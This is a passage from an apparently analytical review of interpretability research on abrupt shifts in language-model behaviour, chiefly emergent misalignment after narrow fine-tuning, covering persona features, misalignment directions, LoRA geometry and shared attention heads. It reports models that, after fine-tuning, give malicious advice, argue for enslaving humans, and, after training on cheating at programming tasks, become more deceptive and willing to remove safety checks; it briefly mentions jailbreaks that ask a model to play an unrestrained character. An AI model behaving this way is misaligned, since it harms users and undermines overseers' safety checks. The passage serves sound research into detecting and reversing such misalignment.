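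Steering between languages gives firmer evidence that the basins matter. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama from English to Chinese, choosing for each token the strength that would move its vector to the bottom of the next basin. On web text, the model's top prediction was then Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for a single strength tuned in advance. Picking the best strength for each token after seeing the results gave 82.4%. A basin's location therefore helps predict where behaviour will change, but the gain over ordinary tuning is modest. They leave the relation between basins and circuits to future work.

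### A tipping point from one attention head

Text alone can also push a model from one kind of output to another. For example, a model might describe the Earth as round several times and then call it flat. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) attributes such shifts to a competition within one "effective" attention head, an imaginary head that stands in for the whole network.

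Johnson and Huo's *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (2025) derives the formula. Let $A$, $B$ and $D$ be vectors for the prompt, good output and bad output. The head uses these vectors directly as queries, keys and values, with no learned matrices and no information about position. After the prompt and $n$ copies of $B$, the head's output is proportional to

$$e^{A\cdot B}A+n\,e^{B\cdot B}B .$$

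The model picks whichever of $B$ and $D$ has the larger product with this vector. Setting the two products equal and solving for $n$ gives

$$n^*=\frac{(A\cdot B-A\cdot D)\,e^{A\cdot B}}{(B\cdot D-B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B}},$$

rounded up. A longer prompt adds one term to the numerator for each of its parts, so text that resembles $D$ more than $B$ brings the tipping point forward.

In their example, $A=(0.383,-0.321)$, $B=(0.820,0)$ and $D=(0.866,0.500)$. The formula gives 2.6, so the output is three copies of $B$ followed by $D$.

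| Copies of B so far | Attention on the prompt | Lead of D over B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −0.143 |
| 1 | 41% | −0.037 |
| 2 | 26% | −0.009 |
| 3 | 19% | +0.004 |

Here the lead passes through zero in small steps, and the output switches suddenly only because the model always picks the option that is ahead.

A run of good output can tip in this way only if $B\cdot D$ is larger than $B\cdot B$, which requires $D$ to be a longer vector than $B$. In the example, $D$ has length 1 and $B$ has length 0.82. If normalisation made them equally long, $B\cdot D$ could never exceed $B\cdot B$. The learned matrices of a real head could still favour $D$, but the formula leaves them out.

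Johnson and Huo's *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) describes a test on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters. They computed $B$ and $D$ by averaging the vectors for six phrases of each kind, taken from the second-to-last layer. Excluding two borderline cases, the formula correctly predicted whether tipping was immediate or delayed in 15 of 16 combinations of model and prompt.

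That 94% is less impressive than it looks, because most of the cases tipped immediately. Always predicting immediate tipping would have been right in 13 of the 18 cases, compared with 16 for the formula. Two failures involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", where the individual words resemble bad output but the sentence does not. The formula has no fitted parameters, but its predictions depend on the choice of phrases and layer. Vectors from the first layer gave wrong predictions, and when Johnson and Huo resampled the six phrases, many of the confidence intervals included zero.

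Johnson and Huo also report that the gaps between the competing dot products grew by a factor of up to 617 from the first layer to the second-to-last, and conclude that later layers amplify the mechanism. But vectors in the residual stream generally get longer with depth, and a dot product grows with the lengths of both vectors. If each vector became 25 times as long with no change in direction, the gap would grow by a factor of 625. The reported growth alone is therefore not evidence that the competition itself became stronger.

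None of this identifies a circuit, because the effective head is a mathematical summary and the test compared its predictions with the output without ablating any real head. *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (2025) came closer by applying a related theory to the actual query and key matrices of GPT-2's 144 heads. For one head, the predicted logit gaps correlated with the model's preferences on 20 prompts, and ablations confirmed that the heads the theory identified pushed the output in the predicted direction. However, the prompts tested factual recall, not a change partway through a text.

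*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) extends the formula to several layers, with one effective head in each. Extra layers delay the tipping point, up to a limit. The formula still leaves out the learned matrices. The paper's measurements on GPT-2, over 360 prompts, are of how widely attention is spread at each depth.

### Examples and steering in log-odds

A prompt can also change a model's behaviour by giving many examples of the new behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat each example as evidence and steering as a change in the model's starting assumptions. If $c$ is the new behaviour and $c'$ is its absence, their formula is

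$$\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}+a\,m .$$

Here $b$ is the starting log-odds, $N$ is the number of examples, and $m$ is the strength of the steering vector. The exponent makes each further example count for less than the one before. The behaviour becomes more likely than not at

$$N^*=\Big(-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

Suppose $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Without steering, the log-odds of the behaviour cross zero at 16 examples and reach +4 at 64. A push that adds 1 to the log-odds moves the crossover to 9 examples, and one that adds 2 moves it to 4. A small push can therefore change whether the behaviour is more likely than not when the model is already near the crossover.

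Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about personality and values. The prompts included example answers that a psychopath would give, for instance, or someone who believes life has no meaning. The researchers fitted the four constants and used them to predict the results for steering strengths left out of the fit. Across five such personas, the average correlation between predictions and results was 0.98, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. Two other models of similar size had overall correlations of 0.98 and 0.97, though one had a lower correlation for the crossover points, at 0.91. Llama-3.1-70B also had an overall correlation of 0.98, but its behaviour changed after far fewer examples.

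This is much stronger support than Johnson and Huo have, because the formula predicts how many examples are needed, not just whether the change is immediate. It comes close to Zhao's fourth test, a reduced model that predicts a threshold. But the predictions interpolate between steering strengths the researchers had already measured on the same task, and the formula must be refitted for each new persona.

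The formula also fails outside a limited range. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards 50% even with many examples in the prompt, and in Phi-4-mini steering had no clear effect. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers.

The smooth curves seem to conflict with activation plateaus, where the logits themselves jump. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many questions, which may explain the difference, since averaging can hide abrupt switches on single questions just as an average loss can hide abrupt changes during training. They note that the formula fits averages better than individual results, so the good fit does not show that the log-odds move steadily on any one question.

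Bigelow and colleagues fitted a curve and intervened along one direction of the stream, but they did not identify a circuit or establish how the model adds up the evidence. The function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt studied are natural candidates, since they represent a task shown by examples. If these heads add up the evidence, ablating them should reduce $\gamma$ and move the crossover to a larger number of examples.

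## Fine-tuning experiments on sudden misbehaviour

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it affects every later run, unlike steering and example prompts, whose effects end with the run. In the experiment that first showed emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued for enslaving humans.

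The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rule, which counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

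Like exact-match accuracy, this rule can make a gradual change look sudden, because a coherent answer starts to count as misaligned when its alignment score falls from 30 to 29. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also cites work in which changing the judge or the threshold substantially changed the misalignment rate for identical answers, so rates from different studies are only roughly comparable.

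### A direction the model already had

Fine-tuning might build a new circuit for harmful answers, or it might strengthen something that the model learned from its original training text, which contains plenty of villains. The amount of change needed is a reason to favour the existing feature. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves an original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

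$$W'=W+s\,BA .$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale, and the number of columns in $B$, which equals the number of rows in $A$, is the rank. For a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000, full fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers, while an addition of rank 1 has only 10,000. With rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a^{\top}$, so the output for an input $x$ changes by

$$s\,b\,(a^{\top}x).$$

The adapter measures its input along one direction and adds a multiple of one direction to its output. If that output goes to the residual stream, the adapter steers the model with a strength that depends on the input. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that one such adapter can be enough to produce emergent misalignment. So small an addition could hardly contain a whole circuit for harmful answers, so most of that circuit must have been in the model already.

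*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find out what fine-tuning strengthens. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder, but it reconstructs the residual stream at one layer instead of predicting the output of an MLP layer. This one had 2.1 million features, with 64 active on each token. The researchers trained it on a middle layer of the base model behind GPT-4o, before any fine-tuning for chat, so its features represent what the model had learned from ordinary text.

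They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and tuned the steering strength for the most promising ones so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. Their grader was stricter than the usual one and checked answers for malicious intent or support for illegal or unethical acts.

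| Version of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 0% |
| Original, steered with "toxic persona" | 57% |
| Original, steered with "sarcastic advice" | 43% |
| Original, steered with "sarcasm/satire" | 38% |
| Original, steered with "sarcasm in fiction" | 23% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 20% |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 56–71% |

In web text, the toxic persona feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its restrictions, especially those that ask the model to play an unrestrained character. Steering the fine-tuned models away from this feature reduced their misalignment by different amounts. OpenAI reported in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) that the misalignment almost disappeared in the model trained on insecure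 code but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

These tests show that the feature can control the behaviour, but they don't explain why training would strengthen the feature. To find out, Wang and colleagues steered the original model with the toxic persona feature, without training the model, and measured its loss on the fine-tuning data. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Training on incorrect advice can therefore reduce the loss by strengthening this feature alone.

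Fine-tuning also weakens some features. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a feature that is most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Fine-tuning reduced this feature's activity more than any other's. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the fine-tuned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. However, steering the original model away from such features made it misaligned only to a limited extent. A single persona that fine-tuning switches on would not explain this asymmetry.

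Persona features also control misalignment in open-weight models. Vetter and colleagues studied four such models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single jailbreak-related feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. As a control, they steered three of the models with features picked at random from those that had changed most. These features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, against 2.2–4.6% for features picked by meaning. But only a fifth of the features picked by meaning produced any misalignment, and the size of a feature's change during fine-tuning did not predict its effect. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning therefore identifies candidate features, but most of them have little influence.

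At least one useful direction keeps its meaning through fine-tuning. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7%. Steering with an honesty vector taken from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. It also raised the model's score on an honesty test above the original model's. The misalignment only fell by about half, so a loss of honesty can't explain the whole change.

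### Why the broad solution wins

According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the task. For a model trained to give bad medical advice, the confined kind would mean giving bad advice only on medical questions.

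The rank-1 adapter shows why the training data might not favour the narrow solution. To misbehave only on medical questions, the adapter would need an $a$ that responds to medical content and little else, whereas to misbehave everywhere it only needs an $a$ that responds to something present in every prompt. If every training question is medical, both versions make the same predictions on the training data and have the same loss, so the outcome depends on which one training reaches more easily. A direction that the model already uses for bad characters makes the broad version easier to reach.

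Reinforcement learning experiments provide some support for this. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding incorrect answers, giving it scores instead of examples to copy, and it still became broadly misaligned. Because a score carries far less information than thousands of written answers, they infer that the model already had a representation of misbehaviour that was easy to activate.

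Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the narrow solution directly by varying the learning schedule in one fine-tuning task. They hoped some runs would settle on a different solution, but none of the strong runs kept better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This would be expected if the narrow solution is hard to reach, although varying the schedule tests only some of the ways to reach it.

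Superposition could explain the misbehaviour without a persona. If fine-tuning pushes the stream along a direction $u$, the reading on any other feature $v$ changes by $v^{\top}u$. If both directions have unit length and the cosine between them is 0.3, $v$ receives 30% of the push, even if the two features have unrelated meanings. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) reports that features of misalignment-inducing data lie closer to features of harmful behaviour than features of other data do. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing examples at random.

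The geometry does not rule out a persona, since related meanings can place directions close together. In both accounts, fine-tuning strengthens existing directions.

### A direction that depends on the training data

A misalignment direction is the average of the residual stream over misaligned answers minus its average over aligned ones. If the direction is general, it should be the same whatever harmful data produced it. Soligo and colleagues had earlier found very similar directions in models trained on different kinds of bad advice, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8.

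Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. Ablating the medical model's direction lowered that model's misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. Since the two directions are nearly orthogonal, removing the second should have barely changed the first, so other directions must also influence how often the model misbehaves.

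Part of the difference comes from format. The advice data are questions and answers, like the test questions, while the insecure-code data are programs to complete. When Li and colleagues changed only the format, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code, the misalignment rate fell by an average of 52.5%.

For each of 822 prompts, the researchers also measured the distance between its representation in the original model and the average representation of the fine-tuning prompts. The nearer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, because the calculation averaged them in groups of up to 20 and used the layer that gave the best result. Still, the same procedure gave only −0.07 without fine-tuning.

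Models that were merely instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. That is a good argument against a two-position switch, but fine-tuning could make a persona feature activate more strongly on prompts that resemble the training data. The feature would then still control the behaviour, and distance from the training data would predict where it became active.

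### Looking for a sudden rotation

None of these results shows that the change during fine-tuning is sudden. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested that claim. It describes an earlier report by Turner and colleagues (2025), who trained a rank-1 adapter and found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes, with an apparent phase transition in the adapter's weights. The sign of this phase transition was a rotation, meaning an abrupt change in the direction the adapter's vector was moving.

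The test compares the vector $v_t$ at training step $t$ with its values five steps earlier and later:

$$c_t=\cos\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\;v_{t+5}-v_t\big).$$

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and $c_t=-1$. A right-angle turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. Two unrelated random moves in a high-dimensional space also give about 0, so noise can look like a turn. Rao and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out very small movements.

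The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. Training alternated between the two kinds of answer in three phases of about 700 steps, with some runs starting on risky answers and others on safe ones. One version of the model had a single rank-1 adapter, like the one in the earlier report, and the other had rank-32 adapters in many parts of the network. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions and had GPT-4o-mini grade them.

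In the rank-1 version, $c_t$ spiked near step 200 of the first harmful phase. In the later phases, it rose and fell repeatedly whether the data were harmful or harmless, and no such spike stood out. The size of the gradient, which had also spiked in the earlier report, showed no clear transition either. Rao and colleagues conclude that these measures do not consistently track misbehaviour.

The evidence against the spike at step 200 is weaker than it first appears. As printed, the comparison pairs the spike from the rank-1 version with misalignment scores from the rank-32 version, so it can't show whether the spike coincided with a change in misalignment within one model. The last phase may not be a fair test either. With the original answers, the rank-1 model stayed aligned during its second round of harmful training. If the plotted values come from that run, the earlier report would give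 no reason to expect a spike in that phase.

The harmless phase is a better test because the behaviour did change quickly. The misalignment rate dropped sharply within five steps (40 examples), with no comparable spike in $c_t$. But $c_t$ needs five steps on each side of a point, so it could easily miss a change that finished within the first five steps of the phase.

This quick recovery depended largely on an unintended difference in length between the safe and risky answers. The safe answers were much longer, so the model could have learned to write differently while it learned to give better advice. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and harmful training could make the recovered model misaligned again. The corrected results therefore don't support the conclusion that a few safe examples give lasting protection.

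Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o recovered quickly from insecure-code training. About 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the broad misalignment, and a similar number of examples of correct health advice left only 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the broad effect can fade while some of the narrow habit remains. The length problem in the financial data is a reason to check whether this recovery was also an artefact, though it does not show that it was.

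Rao and colleagues tested one model, mainly on one dataset, although they saw similar behaviour with medical advice. They used a single model as judge and the usual cut-offs, which can create or hide a jump. Sampling also adds noise. With 400 independent answers and a true rate of 20%, the measured rate would often be off by two percentage points and occasionally by four, and answers to the same question are not fully independent. Their results give reason to doubt that a rotation reliably marks the start of misbehaviour, but they do not establish that the change is gradual.

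Wang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on different mixtures of good and bad answers. With 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. These results show a threshold in the amount of bad data, but they do not show the course of events within one training run, because each copy was trained on a different mixture.

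The feature also indicated misbehaviour that the main test did not detect. After training on examples of cheating in programming tasks, GPT-4o still scored 0% for misalignment on the main test, but the feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. Other tests showed that the model trained on cheating had become more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks.

### Shared heads in three fine-tuned models

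Two fine-tuned models can shift the residual stream in the same direction without using the same parts. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared parts in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. On 168 prompts about other subjects, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. Answers counted only if they had a coherence score of at least 70, a stricter threshold than usual.

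For each model, Haseeb and Tahir calculated a misalignment direction $v$ by averaging the difference in the stream between misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. They chose layer 23 of 36, where all three models had shifted clearly towards their own $v$. They then patched each of the 368 heads in the earlier layers, one at a time, from the fine-tuned model into the original. They scored each head by the resulting change in the cosine between the stream and $v$ at layer 23.

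Three heads, one in layer 18 and two in layer 21, were among the top five for all three models. If each model's top five were chosen at random from the 368 heads, the expected number in all three lists would be about 0.001. All the top heads lay between layers 17 and 22, but choosing only from the 96 heads in those layers would still give an expected number of about 0.01. A better explanation than chance is that all three models were fine-tuned from the same original model, since any of the three fine-tunings could easily strengthen a head that could already write along the misalignment direction.

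To test whether the heads affected behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those from the original model as the fine-tuned model wrote answers. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. These tests used nine other prompts, so the starting rates differ from those above.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
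|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent, so the heads contribute to the misbehaviour. They account for only part of it, particularly in the medical model, where more than half of the misaligned answers remained. On ten further prompts, inserting all five heads into the original model produced about a fifth of the residual stream's full shift towards the misalignment direction for the medical model, and about half for the others.

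The researchers also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between the fine-tuned models and measured how much each model preferred a fixed harmful answer to a fixed harmless one. The swapped outputs restored an average of between 59% and 119% of the heads' usual effect on this preference, which suggests that the heads function similarly in all three models. But the fixed answers all came from the medical model, and a change in preference between given answers may not carry over to what a model writes by itself.

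What separates a shared circuit from a shared direction is where the shift comes from. The shift $\Delta h$ along $v$ is a sum over the model's parts:

$$v^{\top}\Delta h=\sum_p v^{\top}\Delta_p ,$$

where $\Delta_p$ is the change in what part $p$ writes. Suppose the total is 10 in two models. In one, three heads supply 6 and the MLP layers 4. In the other, the same heads supply 1 and the MLP layers 9. Steering against $v$ would work in both models, but replacing the three heads would work well only in the first. The replacement tests of Haseeb and Tahir therefore go beyond evidence of a common direction.

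They still do not show a common circuit, which would also require the same connections. A head's output may change after fine-tuning because its own weights have changed or because an earlier part of the model now sends it different input, and replacing the output does not distinguish the two. The search also did not cover MLP layers or trace what later layers do with the heads' output. Since automated searches can return different circuits for the same model, a convincing comparison would need repeated searches on several training runs of each kind. It should also include a model trained on insecure code, because all three models here were trained on bad advice, the kind of data for which Li and colleagues found similar directions.

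Even a complete match between the finished models would not show that these heads caused the misbehaviour to develop. One could test this by holding the heads' outputs at the original model's values throughout fine-tuning. If broad misalignment still developed at the usual rate through other heads, the models would share a direction, but the misalignment would not depend on this circuit. If the misalignment never appeared, or appeared much later, while the model still learned to give bad advice in the subject it was trained on, the heads would help explain how narrow training produces broad misalignment.
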